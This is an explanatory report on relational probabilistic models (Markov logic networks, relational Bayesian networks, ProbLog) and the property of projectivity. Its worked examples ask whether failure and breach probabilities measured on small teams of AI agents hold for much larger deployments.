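# Do safety probabilities stay stable as the number of agents and objects grows?

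## Models that describe any number of agents or objects

A relational model is a template of rules and numbers that yields a probability distribution for a group of any size. Researchers in statistical relational AI, a field that combines logic with probability, use these models for social networks, databases and other collections of objects whose properties depend on one another. A probability calculated for a small group may not hold for a large one, even though both groups use the same template.

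Suppose engineers test a system of 20 AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out long tasks on their own) and find a security breach in one run out of a hundred. If they plan to run 5,000 of the same agents, they need to know whether the breach rate will stay the same. Jumps of this size already happen. In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that dozens of agents had written. Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) described how a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced it. OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on a single mathematical problem for 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026).

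One response is to test at full size instead of inferring from smaller tests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this because agents that each pass their own safety tests can still fail together. It advises evaluators to assemble all the agents as they will run in deployment and let them interact over many rounds. The advice is sound, but large tests are expensive and sometimes hard to run at all. When Martin and colleagues put about 100 agents on one shared machine, they had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk or processor time ran out. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) acknowledges that much is uncertain about how agents interact at scale, and warns that harmless quirks in single agents might add up to bad outcomes for the whole. Anyone who cannot test at full size has to reason from few agents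 to many, which requires a model in which the number of agents can change while everything else stays fixed.

### Relations, worlds and groundings

Three kinds of statement can describe a domain (or population) of n AI agents. Faulty(x) means that agent x is faulty. Relies(x, y) means that agent x uses the output of agent y. Breach is about the system as a whole and means that a security breach occurs. Faulty is a one-place relation, Relies is a two-place relation, and x and y are variables. Replacing the variables with particular agents gives definite statements such as Faulty(A) or Relies(A, B).

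A possible world assigns true or false to every such statement. With two agents, there are two statements about faults, four about reliance (the notation lets an agent rely on itself) and one about a breach. These seven statements give 2⁷ = 128 possible worlds. With n agents there are n + n² + 1 statements, so 20 agents give 421 statements and more than 10¹²⁶ possible worlds. Nobody could list a probability for each. Koponen (2026), in *Domain Size Asymptotics for Markov Logic Networks*, adds that if such a list has no pattern, it is hard to see what it implies for a domain of another size.

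These models use general rules, such as "if x relies on y and y is faulty, then x is faulty". A grounding of the rule is an instance of it with particular agents in place of x and y. With two agents the rule has four groundings, and with n agents it has n². The model assigns a probability to every world. The marginal for some of the agents is the probability distribution over statements about only those agents, with the rest summed out. For example, the probability that A is faulty is the sum of the probabilities of all the worlds in which Faulty(A) is true.

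### Markov logic: rules with weights

Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov logic networks*, proposed what has become one of the best-known relational models. In ordinary logic a world that breaks a single rule is impossible. In a Markov logic network (MLN) it is only less probable. The network is a list of logical formulas, each with a number called its weight, and the probability of a world is

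P(world) = (1/Z) exp(w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …)

Here w₁ is the weight of the first formula, g₁ is the number of its groundings that are true in that world, and so on for the other formulas. Z is the sum of the exponentials over all possible worlds, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the list has two entries: Faulty(x) with weight −2, which makes faults rare, and the rule about reliance with weight 1.5. Consider a world with two agents in which A relies on B, B is faulty, A is sound, and there is no other reliance. The first formula has one true grounding, Faulty(B). The rule has four groundings, and only "if A relies on B and B is faulty, then A is faulty" is false. The other three are true because their "if" parts are false, which makes an if-then statement true in logic. The exponent is −2 × 1 + 1.5 × 3 = 2.5.

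If A is faulty too and nothing else changes, the exponent becomes −2 × 2 + 1.5 × 4 = 2, so this second world is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61, times as probable as the first. Given everything else in the example, A is therefore faulty with probability 0.61/1.61, or about 0.38. If A relied on nobody, the same calculation would give 0.12.

The smallest case has one formula, Faulty(x) with weight −2, and no rule about reliance. For two agents only four combinations matter:

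| World | True groundings | exp(−2 × true groundings) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent faulty | 0 | 1.000 | 0.776 |
| Only A faulty | 1 | 0.135 | 0.105 |
| Only B faulty | 1 | 0.135 | 0.105 |
| Both faulty | 2 | 0.018 | 0.014 |

The third column sums to Z = 1.289. The marginal probability that A is faulty is 0.105 + 0.014 = 0.119.

Adding agents does not change the probability that A is faulty. Each further agent multiplies both Z and the total for the worlds in which A is faulty by 1 + e^(−2), so the factor cancels. The probability is e^(−2)/(1 + e^(−2)) = 0.119, whether n is 2, 20 or 5,000. Niepert and Van den Broeck (2014), in *Tractability through Exchangeability*, work through the same case with smokers instead of faulty agents and a weight of 1.5, and observe that the individuals are then independent of one another.

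The result is stable because no formula links two agents. This is the simplest way for a model to be projective, a property covered in a later section. If the rule about reliance is added back, each agent appears in 2n − 1 of that rule's groundings, which is 39 with 20 agents and 9,999 with 5,000. The probability that a given agent is faulty may then depend on n.

All this assumes that the modeller knows which agents exist. When the number of agents is unknown but finite, Richardson and Domingos suggest giving each possible number a probability, computing the answer for each and averaging. This accounts for uncertainty about the number of agents, but the answers for different numbers can still disagree.

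### Directed models and the problem of many parents

In a directed relational model, each relation's probability depends on earlier relations, called its parents, and no chain of dependence may return to its starting point. Relational Bayesian networks are an early example, which Jaeger introduced in *Relational Bayesian Networks* (1997).

In the running example, a modeller could start by giving each agent a 0.119 probability of being faulty and a 0.5 probability of relying on each other agent. In a directed model, if Faulty(B) depends on Faulty(A), then Faulty(A) cannot depend on Faulty(B), because that would create a cycle. Koponen considers it an advantage of Markov logic that it can express such mutual influence. Koponen's example is influenza, where whether one person has it affects the chance that another does, and vice versa. A directed model needs a further relation, Misled(x), which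 means that agent x passes on a wrong result that it took from a faulty agent.

Misled(A) then has two parents for each agent y other than A: whether A relies on y and whether y is faulty. That makes 38 parents with 20 agents and 9,998 with 5,000. A small network can use a table that gives a probability for every combination of parent values, but Kazemi, Buchman and colleagues (2014), in *Relational Logistic Regression*, note that ten true-or-false parents already require 1,024 numbers. Thirty-eight would require about 275 billion. Even with unlimited storage, the table would not work in a template, because a table for 20 agents has no entries for a twenty-first.

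So the rule needs a way to combine any number of parents into one probability. Jaeger calls this a combination function. It takes a finite collection of numbers between 0 and 1, possibly with repeats, and returns one number in the same range. It must also return a sensible value for an empty collection, which here occurs when an agent has no others around it.

The usual choice is noisy-or, which treats each parent as a cause with an independent chance of producing the effect. If every faulty agent that A relies on misleads A with probability 0.2, then k such agents mislead it with probability 1 − 0.8^k, which is 0.20 for one agent, 0.67 for five and 0.89 for ten. *Exploiting Structure in Weighted Model Counting Approaches to Probabilistic Inference* (2014) sets out the general form, which has one probability per parent plus a "leak" probability that the effect occurs when none of the listed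 causes is present. In a relational model the agents share one probability, so the rule still applies when more agents are added.

Noisy-or assumes that causes act independently, which is not always true. Jaeger describes a patient whose organs receive repeated doses of radiation. Doses to the same organ accumulate, so they are not independent causes of cancer, though cancers in different organs may be independent of each other. Jaeger handles this by nesting one combination function inside another. Independence is also doubtful for agents built on the same language model, since they may well make the same mistake for the same reason.

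The other common choice is a logistic sum. It adds a constant to the weights of the parents that are true, then passes the total z through the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. With a constant of −4.5 and a weight of 1 for each faulty agent, the probability of Breach is 0.08 when two agents are faulty, 0.62 when five are and 0.97 when eight are. The numbers used to code false and true can change how the rule carries over to a larger population. Kazemi and colleagues fit a rule of this kind to ten individuals, with a threshold at five, and then apply it to twenty. The threshold becomes 5 if false and true are coded as 0 and 1, 10 if they are coded as −1 and 1, and 15 if they are coded as −1 and 0.

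Directed models and Markov logic networks (MLNs) can use the same weighted formulas and still give different probabilities. *Population Size Extrapolation in Relational Probabilistic Modelling* (Poole, Buchman and colleagues, 2014) compares them when one statement is connected to every member of a population, as Breach is to every Faulty(x). Both models give the same probability of a breach if we know which agents are faulty, but they generally differ if we don't. In the directed model, the faults are independent until we learn whether a breach occurred, while in the MLN they become independent only after we learn it. The models differ because an MLN has a single Z for all worlds together, whereas the directed model makes the probabilities add up to 1 separately for each combination of parent values.

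### Exchangeable agents, and agents that are not

So far, the agents have differed only in name. A model is exchangeable if its probabilities stay the same when the objects swap names. Niepert and Van den Broeck explain that, for a row of true-or-false variables, this means the probability depends only on how many are true, not on their order. For relations, Jaeger and Schulte (2018), in *Inference, Learning, and Population Size*, require that two worlds have the same probability whenever renaming the objects turns one into the other. For example, a world in which A is faulty and B and C rely on it must be as probable as the one in which C is faulty and A and B rely on it.

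Agents are exchangeable if any two of them could trade names without changing any probability. Each agent then has the same probability of being faulty, so a single figure describes them all. Exchangeability is weaker than independence, because exchangeable agents can still influence one another. For example, Niepert and Van den Broeck give the formula Smokes(x) ∧ Smokes(y), "x smokes and y smokes", with weight 1.5. If we replace smoking with faults, an agent is faulty with probability 0.82 if no other agent is and 0.99 if one other is.

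According to Jaeger and Schulte, the usual relational models are exchangeable if they name no particular object and do not start from a predefined structure on the domain. Real systems of agents often break one of these conditions. If only agent A holds the administrator's password, a realistic model needs a rule about A in particular, so swapping A with agent B can change the model's probabilities.

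Roles have the same effect. The team in Martin and colleagues' Fermat experiment had one lead, told to divide up the problem, and 999 helpers, told to expect work from the lead. A fault in the lead could affect the whole team. A modeller can fix this by splitting the domain into leads and helpers, each group with its own size and exchangeable members. But then "the same system with 5,000 agents" is ambiguous. A team of one lead and 19 helpers could grow into one lead with 4,999 helpers or 250 leads with 4,750 helpers, and there is no reason to expect both to have the same safety probability.

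Time order is a third case. Jaeger and Schulte mention hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence of moments and usually give different probabilities at different moments. Agents that act one after another form such a sequence. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers changed only the order of the agents. With the small model Llama 3B, the rate at which the system approved requests varied over a range of 59 percentage points. The paper concludes that evaluators of sequential systems should report a distribution over orderings instead of one number. This result from one small model is weak evidence of how large the effect is in stronger models, but it shows that evaluators can't assume position is irrelevant without checking.

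### One template for every domain

Richardson and Domingos describe an MLN as a template that produces networks of very different sizes from different sets of objects, all with the same formulas and weights. Weitkämper (2025), in *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks*, counts this reuse among the main attractions of the whole field, and notes that learning weights from a large domain often takes too much computation to be practical. This makes it attractive to learn them from a small domain and transfer the result.

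Sometimes there is no large domain to learn from. Kazemi and colleagues compare this to drug studies, which draw on very limited groups of patients although doctors apply the results much more widely. In other cases, the modeller chooses the size of the domain. When investigators estimate the probability that a certain person committed a crime, the population of possible culprits could be the neighbourhood, the city or the whole country.

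Koponen shows that applying a model's conclusion to a domain of another size requires the probabilities behind it to be about the same there. For example, a model might give a probability of 0.3 that a random person smokes and 0.1 that the person smokes and has cancer, so that one smoker in three has cancer. If those probabilities differ on a larger domain, someone has to recompute them there, which the template was supposed to make unnecessary. Poole and colleagues call extrapolation from small samples to large ones potentially "very presumptuous", since people in a mob behave quite differently from people in a small group.

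The rest of this report is about which probabilities still hold when we reuse a small-domain result on a larger domain, and what must be true of the model and the agents it describes for them to hold.

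## Projectivity: when adding objects leaves a probability unchanged

A relational model is projective if the probability of any statement about particular agents does not depend on how many other agents there are. This is the ideal case for anyone who wants to reuse a result from a small population. Jaeger and Schulte, who brought the idea from statistics into statistical relational AI, illustrate its appeal with a Facebook group of 100 people. If we learn that Facebook gained 1,000 users in the last hour, and know nothing specific about them, our predictions about the group should not change.

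### The definition and a weaker version

Let Qₙ be the probability distribution that a model gives over the possible worlds with n agents. The model is projective if it meets two conditions:

1. Every Qₙ is exchangeable.
2. For every m smaller than n, the marginal of Qₙ for any m agents is Qₘ.

For example, suppose a model covers 5,000 agents and we sum out every statement that mentions any of 4,980 of them. If the model is projective, the result is the distribution that the same model gives for 20 agents alone. Every probability about those 20 agents, including probabilities about pairs and larger groups, is therefore the same in both domains. The guarantee does not extend to statements that range over the whole domain, such as "no agent is faulty", because they cover 5,000 agents in one domain and 20 in the other.

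Most models have parameters, which are adjustable numbers such as weights. A family of exchangeable models is structurally projective if restricting a model to a smaller group gives a model with the same template, possibly with different parameters. That is, for every parameter value θ and every m < n, there is a value θ′ such that the marginal of Qₙ with θ equals Qₘ with θ′.

Jaeger and Schulte apply these definitions to several small models. In the simplest, each agent relies on each other agent with a fixed probability, say 0.2, independently of everything else. Summing out some agents removes the reliance links that involve them and doesn't change the others, so the model is projective.

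Projectivity does not require independence. Suppose that with probability 1/2 every agent relies on every other, and with probability 1/2 no agent relies on any other. Any two links are then perfectly correlated. But any 20 of the agents still form a complete network with probability 1/2 and an empty one with probability 1/2, whatever n is, so this model is projective.

If the probability of a link is instead θ/n, it falls as the population n grows. With θ = 4, it is 0.2 for 20 agents and 0.0008 for 5,000, so the model is not projective. It is still structurally projective, because the 20-agent model can reproduce the marginal for 20 agents out of 5,000 with a different θ. Changing θ to 4 × 20/5,000 = 0.016 gives a link probability of 0.016/20 = 0.0008.

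Some Markov logic networks fail even the weaker condition. Jaeger and Schulte's example has one formula, which in our running example becomes Faulty(x) ∧ Relies(x, y), "x is faulty and relies on y", with weight w. Suppose that neither A nor B relies on itself or on the other. If they are the only agents, no grounding of the formula is true whether or not A is faulty, so A is faulty with probability 1/2 at any weight. If there are more agents, A might rely on them. A link from A to one of them contributes a factor of e^w if A is faulty and 1 if A is sound, so each further agent multiplies the odds that A is faulty by (1 + e^w)/2. The probability that A is faulty, given no links within the pair, is then:

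| Weight w | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.95 | above 0.99 |

The two-agent model gives 0.50 at every weight, so changing the weight cannot reproduce the other columns. This limits what modellers can achieve by letting weights vary with n, a remedy that a later section examines.

Directed models can fail in the same way. Suppose each agent relies on each other agent with probability 0.5, and each agent it relies on misleads it with probability 0.2, with these chances combined by noisy-or. If A and B are the only agents and do not rely on each other, nobody can mislead A. If there are 20 agents and A and B still do not rely on each other, at least one of the other 18 misleads A with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85.

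### Three tests on the form of the rules

Checking the definition directly would mean comparing distributions for infinitely many domain sizes. Jaeger and Schulte give a test for each of three modelling languages that requires only inspecting the model's rules. A model that passes the test for its language is projective.

A relational Bayesian network is projective if it contains no combination functions. These functions, such as noisy-or, let a statement depend on agents that it does not mention. Without them, every parent of Relies(A, B) is about A, B or both. The statements about any 20 agents then form a closed part of the network, with the same parents and conditional probabilities at every n. Block models meet this condition. They give each agent a random type and let the probability of a link depend on the two agents' types. In Jaeger and Schulte's example, the probability of a link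 is 0.7 between two red agents, 0.4 between two black ones and 0.05 otherwise. The rule for Misled(x) from the previous section does not meet the condition, because it combines the influence of every agent on x.

An MLN is projective if, within each formula, all the atomic statements contain exactly the same variables. Faulty(x) on its own meets this condition, and so does Relies(x, y) ∧ Relies(y, x). "If x relies on y and y is faulty, then x is faulty" does not, because Faulty(y) lacks the variable x. When every formula meets the condition, the model splits into pieces that no formula connects, each about a fixed set of agents. The pieces about agents A and B therefore stay the same as other agents are added. For instance, if Relies(x, y) ∧ Relies(y, x) has weight 0.8, two agents rely on each other with probability e^1.6/(3 + e^1.6) = 0.62 at every n.

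The MLN test is strict because it requires Faulty(A) and Relies(A, B) to be independent, so a model that passes cannot represent faulty agents attracting more or fewer links. Jaeger and Schulte describe their own example of a passing model as somewhat synthetic and leave open whether any practically useful models pass the test.

In ProbLog, the third language, a program assigns probabilities to some facts and uses if-then clauses to derive other statements from them. The program is projective if every variable in the "if" part of each clause also appears in its "then" part. Any derivation of a statement about A and B then uses only facts about A and B, whose probabilities do not depend on n.

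*The generalised distribution semantics and projective families of distributions* (Weitkämper, 2022) compares two ProbLog programs in which smokers tend to be friends with smokers. In one, a person starts smoking either with probability 0.2 or through the influence of a smoking friend. That influence needs a clause about a second person, so the program fails the test. A person alone smokes with probability 0.2, and adding a second person who might influence them raises this to 0.2096. In the other program, people smoke with probability 0.3 and two smokers have an extra chance of becoming friends. The probability of friendship is 0.37 for two smokers and 0.1 for any other pair, at every population size.

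Both programs make smoking and friendship correlated, but only the one in which smoking spreads gives probabilities that depend on the number of people. Likewise, a projective model can describe faulty agents that merely tend to seek each other out. But if faults spread from agent to agent, each added agent is another possible source, so a program that describes the spread will generally fail the test.

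Every model that passes the tests is projective, but a model that fails may still be projective. Weitkämper (2021), in *An asymptotic analysis of probabilistic logic programming*, asked whether the tests capture every projective model that a language can express. For probabilistic logic programs such as ProbLog they do, in the sense that any projective model a program can express can also be expressed by a program that passes the test. Weitkämper's 2022 paper extends this result to every language that separates independent random facts from a deterministic part, however powerful the logic in the deterministic part. For MLNs the answer is no, as discussed below.

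### What projectivity buys

In a projective model, we can answer a question about two agents by modeling only those two. With the relations Faulty and Relies, this means six statements and 64 possible worlds. Without projectivity, the exact answer for a population of 5,000 is in principle a sum over worlds with 25,005,000 statements each. Projectivity also lets us answer the question when the population size is unknown, as in Jaeger and Schulte's example of a person's social network, whose boundary is hard to draw.

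Projectivity also helps modellers learn parameters from a sample. Suppose engineers observe 20 of 5,000 agents and want the parameter value that makes their observations most probable. In general, they must calculate the probability of those observations under the 5,000-agent model. In a projective family, they can use the 20-agent model instead, because it gives the same probability.

This works only if the engineers pick the 20 agents at random. If they start with one agent and follow its links to find the others (snowball sampling), they will see an unusually well-connected group. Even random sampling is not always enough. Jaeger and Schulte construct a projective model in which one parameter θ is both the probability that an agent has some property (faulty, say) and the probability of a link. They then imagine a population in which half the agents have the property and none are linked.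 A sample of two agents has six statements, two about the property and four about links. On average one is true, so the typical estimate of θ is 1/6. The whole population has n + n² statements, of which n/2 are true, so the estimate is 1/(2(n + 1)), or about 0.0001 for 5,000 agents. The estimates differ because statements about links make up a larger share of the total in a larger population. If the property and the links have separate parameters, the sample (on average) and the population both give 1/2 for the property and 0 for links.

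Jaeger and Schulte prove that this repair works in general for relational Bayesian networks without combination functions. Maximising the average log-likelihood over random samples gives the same estimate as using the whole population, provided that each parameter appears only once and the sample has at least as many agents as the largest relation has places.

### A recipe for every projective model

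Two years later, Jaeger and Schulte (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Projectivity for Statistical Relational Models*, described all projective models at once, whatever language they are written in. The description is a recipe that turns random numbers into worlds. For a single two-place relation such as Relies, it has five steps:

1. Draw one number U for the whole population, uniformly between 0 and 1.
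2. Draw a number U_A in the same way for each agent A.
3. Draw a number U_AB in the same way for each pair of agents.
4. Apply a fixed function to U and U_A to decide whether A relies on itself.
5. Apply another fixed function to U, U_A, U_B and U_AB to decide whether A relies on B, B on A, both or neither.

All the draws are independent, and the two functions are the same for every agent, every pair and every n. The function for pairs must also treat the two agents alike, so that swapping U_A and U_B swaps the direction of any link. This makes the model exchangeable.

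In Jaeger and Schulte's example network, two agents are linked with probability 1/2, in a random direction. One function that produces this network gives no link if U_AB is below 0.5. If U_AB is between 0.5 and 0.75, the agent with the smaller number relies on the agent with the larger, and if it is above 0.75, the direction is reversed. Each direction then has probability 0.25.

The models from earlier in this section also fit the recipe. The model with independent links uses only the pair numbers U_AB. A block model uses U_A to choose A's type. The network that is either complete or empty uses only U, with every link present if U is below 0.5 and no links present otherwise.

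Any model built this way is projective, because we can generate the links among 20 agents from the numbers for those 20 alone. Every projective model can also be built this way, though this is harder to prove. The marginals of a projective model all agree with one another, so by a theorem of Kolmogorov they define a single distribution over an infinite population. Hoover (in 1979) and Aldous (in 1981) showed that independent uniform numbers can generate any exchangeable distribution over an infinite array, such as an infinite table of who relies on whom.

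For AI agents, U could stand for something they all share, such as the language model they run on, and U_A for A's own prompt and tools. A projective model can therefore describe a flaw that affects every agent at once, but it cannot represent a third agent whose presence changes what happens between A and B.

The recipe also shows that some rules that work for a few agents cannot hold for many. For example, a buddy system might require that any three agents include exactly one linked pair. Four agents can satisfy this if A is linked with B and C with D, but five cannot. No agent can have two links, because it and its two partners would form a group with more than one linked pair, so five agents can have at most two links. Each link belongs to three of the ten possible groups of three, which leaves at least four groups without a link. Jaeger and Schulte derive the same conclusion from the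 recipe. C's number is drawn just like B's, so an agent that can be linked with B must also have some chance of being linked with both B and C, which the rule forbids.

### The price: networks are dense or empty

In a projective model, the probability p that two given agents have a link is the same for any total number of agents n. Each agent can link to n − 1 others, so its expected number of links is p(n − 1). If p is 0.2, this is 3.8 links among 20 agents and about 1,000 among 5,000. The expected number of links in the whole network is pn(n − 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of n.

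Suppose no agent can have more than d contacts, however large the population. Then p(n − 1) can never exceed d, so p is at most d/(n − 1) for every n. Only p = 0 satisfies this, and then the network has no links. An exchangeable projective network is therefore either dense on average or empty.

In real systems, an agent can often read only a limited number of messages, or may report to a single lead. If all the other agents report to the same lead, the network is a star with the lead at the center. Jaeger and Schulte calculate that two randomly chosen members of a star with n members are linked with probability 2/n, which is 0.1 in a team of 20 and 0.002 in a team of 1,000. If we do not know which agent is the lead, no projective model gives both probabilities.

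The restriction disappears at one fixed size. Jaeger and Schulte show that a projective model can match any distribution of contacts observed in a population of, say, 20. But the model keeps the average share of contacts constant as the population grows, so if the average agent has contact with a fifth of the others in a population of 20, it will also have contact with a fifth of them in a population of 5,000. A good fit at the tested size is therefore no evidence that the model will fit at another size.

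### Why counting triangles breaks projectivity

Statisticians who study social networks encountered the same problem in exponential families. These models use the same formula as an MLN, but they can replace a count of true groundings with any statistic of a world, such as its number of links.

Shalizi and Rinaldo (2013), in *Consistency under sampling of exponential random graph models*, proved that an exponential family is projective if and only if its statistics have "separable increments". This means that when agents join, the possible increases in the statistics, and the number of ways to produce each increase, are the same whatever the existing network looks like. (Their definition of projectivity does not include exchangeability.)

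The proof first computes the marginal probability of an existing network x by summing over all the ways to attach the new agents. This sum equals the old probability of x, times a constant, times a total of exponentials of the increases. The marginal can match the old probability only if that total is the same for every x. Because this has to hold for every value of the parameters, the increases must match one by one.

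Suppose agent C joins two agents, A and B. C can link with neither, with A, with B or with both, so the number of links rises by 0, 1, 1 or 2. These increases are the same whether or not A and B are linked, so a model whose only statistic is the number of links is projective. The number of triangles (three agents who are all linked) can rise only if A and B are linked, and then it rises in one of the four cases. In a model whose only statistic is the number of triangles, with parameter 1, A and B are therefore linked with probability 0.5 when they are alone and (3 + e)/(7 + e) ≈ 0.59 when C is present. Models based on counts of any pattern with three or more agents are not projective for the same reason.

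Projective models can still contain triangles, because the theorem restricts only which quantities an exponential family can use as statistics. Malhotra and Serafini (2022), in *On Projectivity in Markov Logic Networks*, describe a block model in which each node has one of two colours with equal probability. Two nodes are linked with probability 0.9 if their colours match and 0.1 if they differ. Two nodes that share a contact are therefore linked with probability 0.76, compared with 0.5 for two arbitrary nodes. The triangles arise because linked nodes tend to have the same colour, and their probability is the same at every n.

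Shalizi and Rinaldo note that researchers who fit network models often find more clustering than similarity between people explains. They call models with independent pairs, which are the projective ones, "sociologically extremely implausible". Their theorem covers only models that specify a joint distribution for each size and that must be projective at every parameter value. Models that specify how each new observation depends on earlier ones generally avoid the problem. Shalizi and Rinaldo do not know whether their result extends beyond exponential families.

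### Does a finite population need a projective model?

Schweinberger, Krivitsky and colleagues (2020) argue in *Exponential-Family Models of Random Graphs* that a good model need not be projective. They give the example of three people at a party of 30. In a projective model, the probability that those three interact is the same whether or not the other 27 came. Schweinberger and colleagues consider this a strong assumption that many real networks violate.

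They also argue that statisticians can do without projectivity. If the population is finite and its size is known, a statistician can model the whole population, sum out the people nobody observed and estimate the parameters from what remains. This gives the correct likelihood whether or not the model is projective, provided that the way people entered the sample does not distort it. Projectivity only makes the sum easier, and computers can approximate the sum for small populations. Their own application models 108 human brains as networks of 56 regions each.

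A model that isn't projective can still have properties that stabilise as the population grows. Schweinberger and colleagues discuss a network of n agents with independent links, each with probability e^θ/(e^θ + n). If e^θ is 4, the expected number of contacts per agent is 3.2 for 20 agents and 4.0 for 5,000. The model isn't projective because the probability of a link between two given agents falls towards zero as n grows, but the expected number of contacts approaches 4. For a safety question that depends on how many agents can reach a given one, this stability may be more useful than projectivity.

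Shalizi takes the opposite view in the notes *Projectivity in Statistical Models* (2019). In many popular network models, the distribution for 2,499 people differs from the one we get by summing out one person from a network of 2,500. Shalizi asks of such models, "what on Earth do those distributions even mean?" Shalizi also raises the possibility of a weaker property, in which the difference between the two distributions shrinks as the smaller group grows, but leaves open how useful this would be.

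Much of the disagreement depends on where the small group comes from. If engineers observe 20 agents inside a running system of 5,000, the right distribution for those 20 is the marginal of Q₅₀₀₀, and the method of Schweinberger and colleagues can estimate it without projectivity. But a safety test before deployment usually runs 20 agents on their own, so its results come from Q₂₀. Projectivity would make Q₂₀ equal to the marginal of Q₅₀₀₀. Without it, the engineers need another argument to connect the two, and knowing that the final population is finite is not enough.

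### Markov logic with two variables

Malhotra and Serafini found the exact condition for projectivity in MLNs whose formulas have at most two variables. An agent's type is the truth values of all the statements about that agent alone, such as whether it is faulty. For two agents of types i and j, each possible combination of links between them contributes the exponential of the summed weights of the true groundings that involve both agents. The sum of these contributions is f_ij. The MLN is projective if and only if f_ij is the same for all pairs of types.

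Adding an agent of type j multiplies the total weight of a world by f_ij for every existing agent of type i. If all the f_ij are equal, every world gains the same factor, which cancels when we divide by Z. If they differ, some combinations of types gain a larger factor than others, and the probabilities for the existing agents shift.

The previous section left open whether the probability of a fault depends on n under the rule "if x relies on y and y is faulty, then x is faulty", with weight 1.5. Two agents have four possible combinations of links, and two groundings of the rule involve both agents. If both are sound or both are faulty, the rule is always true, so f is 4e³, or about 80.3. If only one is faulty, the rule is false whenever the sound agent relies on the faulty one, so f is 2e³ + 2e^1.5, or about 49.1. These values differ, so the condition fails and the model is not projective.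 With a weight of −2 for Faulty(x), the probability of a fault does depend on n, since it is 0.119 for a single agent and 0.085 for each of two agents.

Malhotra and Serafini also show that the projective MLNs in this class are exactly the block models. This is why Jaeger and Schulte's test for MLNs misses some projective models. The two-colour network above fails the test if we write it as an MLN, because its formulas mention both the colour of one node and the link between two nodes. It is still projective, because the probabilities of link and no link add up to 1 for every pair of colours. Its projectivity depends on the weights as well as the form of the rules, so changing the weights without keeping these totals equal would make it non-projective.

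Weitkämper's 2022 paper on the distribution semantics points out that the result covers only relations between at most two agents, and two variables are too few to express transitivity ("if x relies on y and y relies on z, then x relies on z"). The question remains open for MLNs in general. Block models are also only a small part of all projective models. In a block model, what happens between A and B is independent of what happens between C and D, so the model cannot produce the network that is complete or empty with equal probability. This is a serious limitation when modelling agents that run on the same language model, because one shared flaw could affect every pair at once.

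### When part of the structure is known

The models so far take only the size of the domain as input. *Projective families of distributions revisited* (Weitkämper, 2022) extends projectivity to models that also take known structure as input. In network-based epidemiology, for example, researchers may already have a record of who meets whom and want to model only the spread of the disease. Such a model is projective if it gives the same probabilities for a smaller domain with its known structure, whether we treat that domain alone or as part of a larger one. Weitkämper shows that the main earlier results extend to these models, including the tests on the form of the rules and the recipe with random numbers. A stricter version, σ-projectivity, requires a model to stay projective when some of the relations it generates are given as input instead.

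When the links in a network are known, the model doesn't have to generate them, which removes the problem of dense networks. Suppose every agent in a known network relies on four others. Each agent is faulty with probability 0.1, and a faulty agent misleads each agent that relies on it with probability 0.2. Agent A then misleads agent B with probability 0.02 if B relies on A, and with probability zero otherwise. These probabilities are the same for 20 agents and for 5,000.

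The probability that anybody misleads B, which relies on four agents, is 1 − 0.98⁴ = 0.078. If we model B alone, the probability is zero, so the model is not projective even in the wider sense. But as long as B keeps its four contacts, the probability stays at 0.078 whatever the size of the population. A test that includes B and those four agents would therefore give the right probability for a system of any size. If misled agents can mislead others, the test also has to include the contacts of those contacts, and after enough steps it may have to include the whole system.

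## One agent, every agent, and most agents: three different safety probabilities

In a projective model, the probability that a given agent fails is the same at every population size, but the probability that at least one agent fails, or that most do, can still change with size. These whole-population probabilities often matter more than the per-agent probability. Engineers need to know the probability that at least one agent fails if one agent leaking a password is enough to cause a breach, and the probability that more than half fail if agents approve payments by majority vote.

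### Four populations with the same per-agent probability

Suppose each agent fails on a given day with probability 1 in 10,000, and 10,000 agents run that day without any contact with each other. (A later section covers agents that influence each other.) The expected number of failures is 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, regardless of how the failures are related. But the probabilities for the whole population depend heavily on how the failures are related, as four examples show.

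In the first population, the agents fail independently. All of them work properly with probability 0.9999^10,000 = 0.368, so at least one fails with probability 0.632. The probability that more than half fail is below 10^(−16,000).

In the second, agents fail only when their operator installs a bad update, which happens on one day in 10,000 and breaks every copy. Each agent still fails with probability 0.0001, but they all fail together, so "at least one fails" and "more than half fail" also have probability 0.0001.

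The third population combines the two. There is a 0.00005 probability that a bad update breaks every agent. Otherwise, each agent fails independently with a probability of about 0.00005.

In the fourth, all agents share an unknown failure rate θ drawn from Beta(1, 9999), a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1 with a mean of 1/10,000. Given θ, the agents fail independently, so the probability that none of n agents fails is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Averaging this over the distribution gives 9999/(9999 + n), so at least one agent fails with probability n/(9999 + n). Engineers would arrive at Beta(1, 9999) if they first treated every failure rate as equally likely and then saw 9,998 independent tests without a failure.

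| Cause of failures | A given agent fails | At least one of 10,000 fails | At least one of 1,000,000 fails | More than half of 10,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0001 | 0.632 | above 0.99 | below 10^(−16,000) |
| One shared cause | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Half shared, half independent | 0.0001 | 0.39 | above 0.99 | 0.00005 |
| Shared unknown rate, Beta(1, 9999) | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.99 | below 10^(−1,800) |

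A shared cause makes it less likely that at least one agent fails, because the failures fall on the same few days. It makes it more likely that most agents fail, for the same reason. Engineers who wrongly assume independence will therefore overestimate the risk of a first failure and greatly underestimate the risk of a mass failure. (The effect on "most" reverses if the per-agent probability is above one half. If each agent fails with probability 0.6, a majority of a large independent population almost certainly fails, while a single shared cause gives only 0.6.)

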